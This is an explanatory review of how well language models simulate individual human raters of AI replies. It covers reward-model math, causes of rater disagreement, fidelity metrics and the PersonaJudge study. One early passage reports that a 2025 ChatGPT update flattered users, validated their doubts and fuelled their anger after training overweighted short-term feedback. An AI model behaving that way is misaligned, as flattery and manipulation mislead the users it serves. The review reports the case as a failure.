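# Simulated raters: how well AI models reproduce people's judgments of AI dialogue responses, and what this depends on

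## What is a simulated rater, and why model individual people?

A simulated rater is a language model that predicts how a particular person or group of people would judge an AI assistant's replies. It works from data about these people, called raters: their past judgments, spoken reasons, a log of clicks and scrolls, or a profile describing their background and stated values. A simulator's fidelity is how closely its predictions match the raters' actual judgments. Developers want such predictions because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and because the usual ways of using those judgments blend many people's tastes into one.

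In a typical judgment, a rater reads two replies to the same user message and answers prefer A, neutral or prefer B. For example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Reply A gives a numbered list of factors to consider in 356 words, and reply B says in 53 words that it comes down to personal preference. This pair comes from MultiPref, a public dataset in which four people judge each pair of replies. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses it as an example of disagreement among the four raters.

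### What developers do with the judgments

Developers use judgments like this one to train assistants. The common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with a reward model, which reads a dialogue and a reply and gives the reply a single score, higher for replies that people tend to prefer. Developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on new examples to change its weights. The assistant then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the assistant more likely to write replies that score highly.

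Paid raters still contribute to this process in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection". OpenAI also trains on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that ordinary users give ChatGPT's answers, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that an update released in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger, and that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI concluded that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

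The same kind of judgment is used to evaluate models. On LMArena, a public website, visitors see replies from two anonymous models side by side and vote for the better one or declare a tie. The site, then called Chatbot Arena, had gathered over 1.5 million votes on more than 100 models when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described it in *Chatbot Arena*. When human votes would take too long, developers show a general-purpose language model the dialogue and both replies and ask which is better. A model used this way is called a language-model judge, and one that receives no information about any rater is a base judge.

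A developer can turn a base judge into a simulated rater without any training through in-context learning, which means including a few of the rater's past judgments in the prompt. Each example contains a dialogue, its two replies and the rater's choice, and the model uses the examples to predict how the same person would choose next. The alternative is to fine-tune a model on the rater's judgments, which usually takes more data.

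### One score for everybody

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, and σ converts their difference into a probability. Suppose the long necklace reply scores 0.4 and the short one 1.2. The difference is −0.8 and σ(−0.8) is about 0.31, so the model predicts that 31% of judgments will favour the long reply and 69% the short one. Equal scores would give 50%. Training adjusts r until the probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

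The function r takes a dialogue and a reply as input, but not the rater. Imagine two crowds of 100 people. In one, each person picks the short reply with a probability of 69%. In the other, 69 people always pick the short reply and 31 always pick the long one. Both crowds produce about 69 votes for the short reply, so both produce the same r, even though nobody in the second crowd has a 69% chance of picking it. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists several presumptions behind the method, including that one model can represent many users' preferences by aggregating them. Giving each rater j a separate function r_j would remove this presumption, but would require data about each rater.

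Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyze what the shared function computes when the rater's identity is hidden context, meaning that it affects the choice but isn't given to the reward model. They prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry model ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability, across raters, that a reply beats the alternatives. This ranking counts each comparison equally, regardless of how much the rater has at stake.

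Their example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 80% of users are well off and value other content at 1 and Pell information at 0, while the remaining 20% value other content at 0 and Pell information at 10. Averaged over all users, Pell information is worth 2 and the other content 0.8. But 80% of comparisons favour the other content, so its fitted score is higher by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, and training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out.

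In practice, a model trained on pooled preferences can pick up some of the hidden context, because people with different tastes also tend to ask different questions. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model can learn tastes that go with certain kinds of prompt. There is also no easy substitute for counting votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting numerical ratings by least squares would recover the average value, but this helps only if one person's 10 means the same as another's, which seems hard to guarantee.

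### Why raters disagree

Pooling ratings would be a sensible remedy if disagreement were mostly carelessness, since many random slips cancel out. Zhang and colleagues examined whether it is, using MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five people score each reply from 1 to 5. Raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, even after the team set aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The team then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes, often several to a pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, and errors in the replies, which raters may overlook or weigh differently, in 14% and 24%.

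Raters' values also affect which response they prefer. For example, one MultiPref user asked for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, and one reply rejected the idea while the other suggested some methods. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 papers on rater disagreement, cites evidence that moral values shape judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. It also cautions against inferring a person's judgments from their group. Demographic traits help explain ratings of socially charged material such as toxic language, but they explain other ratings much less consistently.

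People with the same values may still interpret a task differently. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one assistant described itself as a robust database and another printed a database command prompt, and both seem reasonable interpretations. The rating criteria can also be open to interpretation. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) deliberately let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Anthropic researchers who judged some of the same pairs of responses agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

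Raters are also inconsistent. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and "signal" when it comes from beliefs and experience. Noise is common. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which people gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart, and favoured the same reply both times in 68% of cases. This self-consistency, a rater's agreement with their own earlier judgment, was 74% where they had first called one reply much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a small sample, but the result fits the expectation that self-consistency falls as the choice gets closer.

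Some apparent disagreement between raters is only a difference in how willing they are to call a tie. When people compared research proposals for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two raters gave the same verdict on 44% of items and chose opposite winners on 10%. On the other 46%, one rater chose a winner and the other called a tie. Agreement figures therefore depend heavily on how researchers handle ties. *Style Over Substance* (2023) attributes a reported agreement of about 80% between language-model judges and crowdworkers to the removal of ties and inconsistent judgments. With those included, agreement was about 60%.

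Zhang and colleagues conclude that raters disagree more because of individual taste than because of error, and that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influence over 75% of disagreements. The conclusion seems broadly right, but the figure is probably too high for disagreement in general, because their filter removed many of the near-ties on which people waver most. They also inferred the causes from existing data without asking the raters.

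Pooling ratings reduces noise, but it also removes information about how much people disagree. A majority vote turns a 3–1 split and a 4–0 split into the same label. Reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on such labels gave one reply about as large an advantage on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, and training on every individual label didn't fix this. Skywork, a leading open reward model of 2024, gave the reply it scored higher an average winning probability of 84% where raters agreed on a winner and 76% where most of them had called a tie.

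### Consensus, population or person

A model of human judgment can try to predict the consensus label, the distribution of judgments in a population, or one person's judgment. Suppose 100 people judge the necklace pair: 55 prefer the short reply, 30 prefer the long one and 15 are neutral. The consensus label is "short", the label most raters gave. The distribution is 55% short, 30% long and 15% neutral. The individual judgments are the choices each of the 100 people made, such as Maria's preference for the long reply.

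Doing well at one of these doesn't guarantee doing well at the others. A model that answers "short" for everybody gets the consensus right and matches 55 of the 100 people, but its predictions show no disagreement among them. A model that draws each answer at random in the proportions 55, 30 and 15 comes close to the true distribution, but matches only about 42 people on average (0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15² ≈ 0.415).

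The consensus label is often enough for cheap evaluation. A developer who wants to know which of two versions most people will like doesn't need to know who would disagree. Base judges serve this purpose, as did AlpacaFarm, a 2023 system that replaced crowdworkers with language models so that researchers could try out training methods at low cost.

The distribution of ratings matters to anyone auditing whose views are missing. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used ratings from a representative sample of Americans to examine what happens when a small panel picks one chatbot for everybody. Panels of 100 white participants chose chatbots that looked slightly better for the whole population than those chosen by representative panels, but left non-white participants worse off. When the most popular chatbot's reply was among those offered, it was people's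 first choice only 45% of the time.

Personalising an assistant's replies requires knowing how a particular person would judge them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues note that assistants with hundreds of millions of users now personalise their replies, typically by inserting information about the user into the prompt. They also note that academic researchers usually test newer methods on simulated users. If those simulations are inaccurate, a method can do well in testing even though real users don't prefer its replies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of replies to their own past ChatGPT queries, with one reply in each pair written with access to their personal memories and the other without. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalised reply in 38.7% of cases and the plain one in 41.9%. A language-model judge with access to the same memories predicted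 their strong preferences only 59.6% of the time, and it chose the personalised reply much more often than they did.

### The Helpful and Harmless dataset and PRISM

Much of the research on simulated raters draws on two collections of human judgments. To build Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with the company's models and choose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness part, people asked for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful replies, such as help planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one. The team gathered about 118,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 44,000 of harmlessness. It dropped every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference, so the dataset contains no ties. Most of the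 data also came from a small group, with roughly 20 people accounting for about 80% of it when the team vetted its most prolific crowdworkers.

Such labels are better suited to training a shared reward model than to studying individuals. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept the dialogues but collected new judgments from 32 trained raters, with neutral as a full option.

The PRISM dataset links each rating to the person who gave it. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to census data in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. They then talked to chatbots from a pool of 21 about anything they liked, something that mattered to them, or something controversial where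 they lived. After the opening message, they rated up to four replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the system recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. They received no guidelines on what made a reply good. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies.

A slider records how much better a rater finds one reply than another, but it takes more effort to use, and people may use the scale differently. The sample still leans white, Western and educated. The replies come from models that are now three years old and were told to stay within 50 words, so ratings of them are a poor guide to how people would judge a long answer from a current assistant. Two years later, 530 of the participants returned for PRISM-X, in which Kirk, Liu and colleagues ran the same experiment on them and on a simulated counterpart of each.

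## How is fidelity measured, and what counts as a good score?

To test a simulated rater, researchers hold back some of a person's judgments, have the model predict them, and compare the two. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of predictions that match. With three possible answers (prefer A, neutral and prefer B), this is called three-way accuracy. What counts as a good score depends on the rater. An accuracy of 52% is poor for a rater who answers neutral half the time, since always predicting neutral would do almost as well. It could be respectable for a rater who uses all three answers equally and often changes their mind.

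### Accuracy, recall, kappa and tau

Suppose a rater judges 60 pairs of replies and answers neutral 30 times, A 18 times and B 12 times. A rule that always predicts neutral gets 30 right, an accuracy of 0.50. A simulator gets 31 right, an accuracy of 0.517, with its predictions spread as follows:

| Rater's answer | Predicted neutral | Predicted A | Predicted B | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (30) | 12 | 10 | 8 | 0.40 |
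| A (18) | 3 | 12 | 3 | 0.67 |
| B (12) | 2 | 3 | 7 | 0.58 |

Recall is the share of the rater's uses of a label that the simulator predicts correctly. The simulator's mean recall over the three labels is 0.55. The always-neutral rule has a recall of 1 for neutral and 0 for the other two, so its mean is 0.33. The two have almost the same accuracy, although the simulator correctly predicts 19 of the rater's 30 preferences and the rule predicts none.

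Mean recall gives the 12 B judgments as much weight as the 30 neutral ones, so it understates the simulator's main fault, which is to predict a preference on 18 of the 30 pairs where the rater had none. Both scores also count reversing the rater's preference as no worse than confusing a preference with neutral. Only 6 of the simulator's 29 errors are reversals and the other 23 are confusions with neutral, but a developer who wants to personalise replies would probably worry more about the 6 reversals.

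Cohen's kappa adjusts accuracy for the agreement that two sets of labels would show by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each set uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the always-neutral rule, p_o and p_e are both 0.50, so kappa is 0. The simulator predicts neutral 17 times, A 25 times and B 18 times, which gives p_e = (30 × 17 + 18 × 25 + 12 × 18) / 60² ≈ 0.33 and a kappa of about 0.28.

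Kappa becomes misleading when one label dominates. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use remembered preferences, two people checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. A simulator of someone who nearly always gives the same answer could have the same problem, so kappa is best read alongside accuracy and label counts.

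Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If people rank four chatbots W, X, Y, Z and simulated raters rank them X, W, Y, Z, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs and tau is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. Swapping two neighbouring chatbots in a ranking lowers tau by the same amount whether their scores are almost level or far apart.

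Tau also doesn't measure how well simulators predict individual people's preferences. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer W to X, and the simulators also produce 60 votes for W. The ranking is correct and tau is 1, but as few as 20 of the 100 predictions may be right, because the simulated votes for W can come from the wrong people.

### What a simulator has to beat

A simulator can score well without learning anything about the person it simulates, so researchers compare it with predictors that have less information. Uniform random guessing is the easiest to beat, with an expected accuracy of 0.33 when there are three labels.

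The base judge is harder to beat because it can use qualities that most people value in a reply, such as correctness. If the simulator and the base judge use the same model and differ only in whether they have the rater's data, the simulator's gain is the effect of that data. To keep everything else the same, *PersonaJudge* (He et al.) asks both first whether the rater has a preference and then, if so, which reply they prefer.

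Even a clear gain over the base judge may have little to do with the individual, because any worked examples show a model how to do the task and, for instance, that neutral is a common answer. He et al. tested for this by using demonstrations from another person. They kept the model, the type of data and the number of demonstrations fixed, and changed only whose judgments the model saw. If the target rater's own demonstrations do no better than a stranger's, the simulator hasn't been personalised in any useful sense.

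The own-majority baseline uses the person's data only to find their most frequent label, which it then predicts every time. In the example above, it always predicts "neutral", and the simulator gets one more item right. Exactly one of the two is right on 37 of the 60 items, the simulator on 19 and the baseline on 18, which is no evidence of an advantage. With 60 items and an accuracy near 0.5, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so a convincing comparison needs many raters. He and colleagues tested 21 raters per task on 60 judgments each and, averaged over all their set-ups, found no reliable advantage over this baseline.

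A simulator may also succeed because the target rater is typical. To check this, its score can be compared with that of the consensus label, which should come from the other raters only. Three raters choosing among three labels at random would show why. When at least two of them agreed, each rater would match the majority label 71% of the time, because their own label helped decide it. When the other two agreed, the third would match them only 33% of the time. In *PersonaJudge*, the strongest group predictor is the majority of an item's three human labels, including the target rater's own, which gives it an unfair advantage. He and colleagues did leave out the rater's own label when measuring how far each rater departs from the group.

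They also looked separately at the items on which a rater disagreed with the consensus. Uniform random guessing would be right on a third of these, so 0.33 seems a fairer baseline than zero, the score a predictor gets by always giving the consensus answer. Compared with zero, any correct prediction would look like knowledge of the individual rater.

The own-majority baseline and the consensus of other raters are probably the most informative of these comparisons. A simulator that clearly beats both must have learned something about this person's preferences that can't be inferred from their most common answer or from other people's ratings.

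### The ceiling set by self-consistency

Even an ideal simulator will mispredict some judgments if the rater wouldn't give the same answers twice. Still, the highest score a simulator could reach is usually above the agreement between the rater's first and repeated judgments.

Take a choice between A and B with no neutral option. Suppose the rater has a stable leaning on each pair and follows it with probability p, independently each time. The two answers agree if both follow the leaning or both go against it:

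repeat agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If a rater's repeat agreement is 0.80, the probability that they give the answer they lean toward is p = (1 + √(2 × 0.80 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.89. A simulator that always predicts that answer is therefore right 89% of the time. This is higher than the rater's agreement with themselves because both answers in a repeat test are noisy, while the simulator's prediction stays the same.

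The calculation assumes that p is the same for every pair, which is unlikely. If the rater is instead certain about 60% of pairs and tosses a coin on the other 40%, the repeat agreement is still 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80, but the best possible accuracy is also 0.80. More generally, if q = 2p − 1, the repeat agreement is the average of (1 + q²)/2 over all pairs, and the best possible accuracy is the average of (1 + q)/2. Since q lies between 0 and 1, its average can't be lower than the average of q² or higher than the square root of that average. For any mix of pairs, a repeat agreement of 0.80 therefore means that the best possible accuracy is between 0.80 and 0.89.

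A neutral option widens the gap between a rater's agreement with themselves and the best accuracy a simulator can reach. The repeat agreement on an item is the sum of the squared probabilities of the three answers, and the best accuracy is the largest of those probabilities. A rater who would answer A 70% of the time, neutral 20% and B 10% agrees with themselves 54% of the time, but a simulator could be right 70% of the time by always predicting A.

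It is also doubtful that a person's first and second answers are independent. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. People whose tastes change between answers look less consistent, even if each answer accurately reported what they liked that day.

Recent measurements of self-consistency are few and small. If the 68% repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came from a pure two-way choice, the ceiling would lie between 0.68 and 0.80. This range is rough because participants could also answer "about the same", and because with 75 comparisons the true repeat rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%. Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers tested models only on strong ones. This makes the test cleaner, but the scores probably overstate how well the models predict everyday judgments, many of which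 are close.

*InterSocialBench* (2026) found even less consistency in a different task. Participants read scenarios about a companion robot and chose what it should do. One scenario appeared twice, and participants' top choices matched in 43 of 99 cases. The paper does not treat this as a ceiling on prediction, because one repeated item per person isn't enough to distinguish inattention from a real change of preference. This seems right, and the figure also isn't directly comparable with agreement on chatbot replies.

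He et al. didn't retest their raters, which they list as a limitation. Without a retest, it is hard to tell whether a modest score is due to a weak simulator or an inconsistent rater. If a retest puts the ceiling for a rater at about 0.70 and the best baseline reaches 0.50, a simulator that scores 0.60 has covered half the distance between them, which is a better result than the raw score suggests.

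### When more than one answer is reasonable

People may also give different answers to the same question because they consider more than one answer correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Unlike disagreement between raters, it can occur within one person. For example, a rater may see that a comment is toxic on one reading and harmless on another. A forced-choice question requires them to pick one answer, while a response-set question lets them mark every answer they find reasonable.

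Suppose 100 raters decide whether a comment is toxic. Of these, 20 consider only "yes" reasonable, 50 consider only "no" reasonable, and 30 consider both reasonable. If those 30 split evenly when forced to choose, the result is 35 "yes" and 65 "no". A language-model judge might rate the same answers as reasonable in the same proportions but always choose "yes" when both are. It would then answer "yes" 50% of the time and appear to disagree with the raters, even though it differs from them only in how it breaks ties.

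The forced choices also don't show how many raters found both answers reasonable. A group with 35 firm "yes" raters, 65 firm "no" raters and nobody in doubt would produce the same 35–65 split. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people choose, researchers can recover the response sets from forced choices only if the question offers an option for every possible set. A yes-or-no question therefore needs a "maybe" option, with instructions to use it when both answers are reasonable, and a comparison of two replies needs a tie option.

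This is a good argument for keeping neutral as a full option when testing simulated raters. But its meaning needs to be clear, because a rater might answer neutral when two replies are equally good, when both are bad, or when each is better in a different way. He and colleagues acknowledge that the neutral judgments in their study probably come from several such processes, which they don't separate.

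Indeterminacy can change which judge looks best. On a toxicity task with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Guerdan and colleagues then used response sets to measure how often each model would make the same decision as people about which comments to filter out. Mistral Small ranked first on this measure, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 30% worse. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and reports that the largest loss from choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement was 31%.

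These are worst cases, and they rest partly on assumptions. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the team had to assume how often a rater who gave one answer would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of values based on the models' behaviour. When the assumed rate was below about 20–30%, judges chosen using the best forced-choice measure were almost as good as those chosen using response sets.

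In these experiments, asking both kinds of question about 100 items was enough to correct most of the distortion in the remaining forced-choice data. A study of individuals could do something similar by asking each rater, on a sample of pairs, whether they would also have accepted the other answer. A wrong prediction is a much less serious error when the rater would have accepted either answer.

### The alternative annotator test

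Accuracy and kappa have no built-in threshold for a good score. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a standard under which a model may stand in for a human rater if it represents the rest of the group about as well as a typical member does. The test needs at least three raters and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 items.

It begins by setting one rater aside. For each item, the researchers calculate the share of the remaining raters who agree with the model and the share who agree with the excluded rater. Suppose three raters answer A, A and neutral, and the model answers A. With the third rater excluded, the model matches both remaining raters and the excluded rater matches neither, so the model wins the item. With the first rater excluded, the model and the excluded rater each match one of the two remaining raters. This is a tie,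 which counts in favour of both.

The researchers then average over items. Suppose that on 100 items the model does at least as well as the excluded rater on 80, and the rater does at least as well as the model on 75, with 55 ties included in both counts. The model's "advantage probability" is then 0.80 and the rater's is 0.75. Because a model is much cheaper than a person, the test subtracts an allowance ε from the rater's probability: 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. With an allowance of 0.1, a paired t-test checks whether 0.80 is significantly higher than 0.65. Here it is, with a p-value of about 0.01.

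The procedure repeats this for every rater and applies a correction that limits the expected share of false wins to 5%. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed with some form of prompting on every dataset except MT-Bench, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations, the task closest to the judgments discussed here. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of MT-Bench items, and pairs of experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, yet GPT-4o didn't win against any of the three experts on the full dataset. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because MT-Bench had only about two ratings per item, which usually left one person to compare with. The test is hard to pass when human judgments are that sparse and inconsistent.

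A successor test doesn't require the same people to rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. The model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. The paper tested 201 combinations of 18 models and 20 datasets. With step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 combinations (35%). With the best prompting method for each combination, they passed in 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is no longer among the strongest models, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompting method.

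Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that a model answering at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle more than two raters. They recommend using the test only when alpha is 0.2 or above. MultiPref, at 0.28, meets this threshold, but most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs don't.

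Both tests measure how well a model represents a group, so passing them isn't evidence that it reproduces an individual's judgments. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with discrete labels, the ideal judge under their test always predicts the majority vote. A perfect simulator of a rater who often disagrees with the majority would tie with that rater on every item, lose to most of the other raters and probably fail the test.

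A model can also pass overall but fit a minority of raters poorly. On DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues drew panels from all raters. When they repeated the test separately in 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B of the four passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

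## Can a few past judgments predict a person's next one?

Seeing a few of a rater's past judgments makes a language model slightly better at predicting their next one. *PersonaJudge* tested this in detail and found an average gain of one to three percentage points over a base judge. Its recommended setting gained almost ten points on one of the two tasks. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from learning about the individual rater.

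### The PersonaJudge experiment

He and colleagues recruited 32 professional raters from an in-house annotation team. Twenty-one judged which of two replies was more helpful and 21 judged which was more harmless, including ten who did both. For each task, the researchers took 700 dialogues of three to five turns from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and randomly assigned each one to three raters. Each rater judged 100 pairs per task, which gave 4,200 judgments across the two tasks. The interface logged clicks, scrolls and pauses during each judgment, and the raters later explained their decisions aloud while watching a replay.

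For each rater and task, the researchers kept 60 judgments for testing and used the other 40 as a pool of demonstrations. They then varied three things:

- **Type of data:** judgments alone, judgments with interface telemetry, judgments with retrospective reasoning, or all three together.
- **Number of demonstrations:** one, two, four or eight.
- **Model:** Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 or Amazon Nova Premier.

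This makes 64 settings. With 21 raters and 60 test judgments each, the models made 80,640 predictions per task.

PersonaJudge relies entirely on in-context learning and changes no model weights.

### Two questions for each prediction

The simulator first predicts whether the rater has a preference. The prompt tells the model to copy the rater's pattern of judgment rather than apply its own criteria. It then shows the demonstrations, each marked 1 for "no preference" or 2 for "has a preference", followed by the new dialogue and its two replies. If the model answers 1, the predicted judgment is neutral and the process ends.

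If the model answers 2, it gets another prompt to predict which reply the rater prefers. This prompt includes only demonstrations in which the rater preferred one of the replies, marked 1 if they preferred A and 2 if they preferred B.

The researchers balanced the demonstrations in both prompts. With four demonstrations, the prompt for the first question contains two neutral judgments and two preferences, and the prompt for the second contains two preferences for A and two for B. A single demonstration can't be balanced, so its label is random. Two of the helpfulness raters chose neutral so rarely that their simulators skip the first question and always choose a reply.

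The base judge answers the same two questions without demonstrations.

### Average and best accuracy

The simulated raters had an average three-way accuracy of 0.480 on harmlessness and 0.510 on helpfulness across all 64 settings, compared with 0.452 and 0.496 for the base judge across the four models. They beat the base judge built on the same model in 43 settings on harmlessness and 50 on helpfulness. When the demonstrations contained only judgments, the simulated raters averaged 0.489 and 0.501. Adding spoken reasons raised these averages, and adding telemetry lowered them.

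He and colleagues recommend using Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight demonstrations that include spoken reasons. This setting scored 0.581 on harmlessness, 9.9 points above the same model's base judge (p = 0.046), and 0.558 on helpfulness, 5.8 points above it (p = 0.008). Each gain is statistically significant when considered on its own.

These gains are probably overestimates, because the recommended setting is one of the best of 64 on the same test items, and with that many settings some will do well by luck. After correcting for this, the researchers found significant differences from the base judge in only 3 of the 64 settings on harmlessness and in none on helpfulness. The recommended setting can't be one of the three, since its p-value would have had to be roughly 0.002 or lower. Testing it on new judgments would show how much of the 9.9-point gain remains.

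Average accuracy rose as the number of demonstrations increased from one to four, but barely changed with eight. On harmlessness, it was 0.444 with one demonstration, slightly lower than with none. It then rose to 0.472 with two, 0.500 with four and 0.503 with eight. On helpfulness, it was 0.491 with one, 0.511 with two and 0.519 with both four and eight.

The choice of demonstrations may matter as well as their number. The researchers sampled them only once for each rater and setting, and accuracy varied widely for some raters. For one harmlessness rater, average accuracy was 0.30 with one demonstration, 0.78 with four and 0.61 with eight. Repeating the experiment with several samples would show whether accuracy really levels off after four demonstrations for most raters.

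The choice of model made little difference. Average accuracy ranged from 0.464 to 0.502 on harmlessness and from 0.503 to 0.517 on helpfulness, and the only significant difference was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet on harmlessness. But all four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their similar scores are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, which might infer more from the same eight examples.

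### The gain comes from neutral answers

The paper's averages also let us work out where the improvement comes from, although He and colleagues don't do this calculation. The raters answered neutral on 44% of harmlessness pairs and 31% of helpfulness pairs. The base judges answered neutral on at most 4%, so they got nearly all the neutral judgments wrong. Their accuracy on harmlessness was still 0.452, so they must have picked the reply the rater preferred on about 80% of the pairs where the rater had a preference (0.452 / 0.56 ≈ 0.8).

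On harmlessness, the simulated raters correctly predicted 36% of the neutral judgments, but only 61% of the preferences for A and 55% of those for B, well below the base judge's 80%. This is partly because they predicted neutral on about a fifth of the pairs where the real rater had a preference. When a simulated rater and the real rater both chose a reply, they chose the same one only about 72% of the time. On helpfulness, they did so about 70% of the time, roughly the same as the base judge.

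Averaged over all 64 settings, the demonstrations helped models predict when a rater would have no preference, but not which reply the rater would prefer. The demonstrations may help more in the better settings.

The paper's tables are also inconsistent about how often the simulated raters answered neutral on harmlessness. One table gives between 10% and 20%, depending on the model, while the breakdown of errors implies about 27%. Both figures are far below the human raters' 44%.

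### Does it matter whose judgments the model sees?

He and colleagues reused existing predictions to compare each rater's own demonstrations with those of other raters. Three people had judged each pair, so the models had usually already predicted another rater's judgment of the same pair from that other rater's demonstrations. The researchers scored these predictions against the target rater's answer.

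Predictions were more accurate with the target rater's own demonstrations than with another rater's. Accuracy was 0.477 versus 0.450 on harmlessness and 0.515 versus 0.471 on helpfulness, and both differences are statistically significant. Accuracy was higher with the rater's own demonstrations for 15 of the 21 harmlessness raters and 20 of the 21 helpfulness raters.

This is the study's best evidence that the models learn something about individuals. It is more convincing because the study assigned dialogues at random, so the dialogues themselves contain no clues about a person's interests. When people write their own questions to a chatbot, past dialogues can reveal their interests even if the model ignores which replies they chose.

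| Demonstrations | Harmlessness: own | Harmlessness: another's | Difference | Helpfulness: own | Helpfulness: another's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.445 | −0.002 | 0.496 | 0.456 | +0.040 |
| 2 | 0.471 | 0.447 | +0.024 | 0.516 | 0.473 | +0.043 |
| 4 | 0.496 | 0.454 | +0.042 | 0.522 | 0.474 | +0.048 |
| 8 | 0.501 | 0.460 | +0.041 | 0.525 | 0.483 | +0.042 |

On harmlessness, the advantage is negligible with one demonstration and grows with more. On helpfulness, it is already four points with one demonstration and hardly changes with more. He and colleagues present the harmlessness pattern as a general result and take it as a sign of genuine personalisation.

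A small part of the helpfulness advantage may come from the two raters whose simulators never answer neutral. The researchers made that exception based on how they knew these two people used the scale, and simulators built from another rater's demonstrations usually don't benefit from that knowledge. But this can't explain why the advantage appeared for almost every rater. It remains unclear why a single example would not help a model predict a person's harmlessness judgments but would help as much as eight examples do for helpfulness.

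### Comparison with the rater's most common answer

The own-majority baseline is harder to beat. Averaged over all settings, the simulated raters were 1.9 points below it on harmlessness and 4.2 points above it on helpfulness, and neither is a significant improvement. On their conference poster, He and colleagues describe the individual signal as modest and say their method complements consensus judges but does not replace them.

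The recommended setting looks better, scoring 0.581 on harmlessness and 0.558 on helpfulness. The averages imply that the own-majority baseline scores about 0.50 and 0.47, so the setting would lead by eight or nine points. But the paper doesn't report a significance test for this comparison, and the same doubt about picking a setting after seeing the results applies here.

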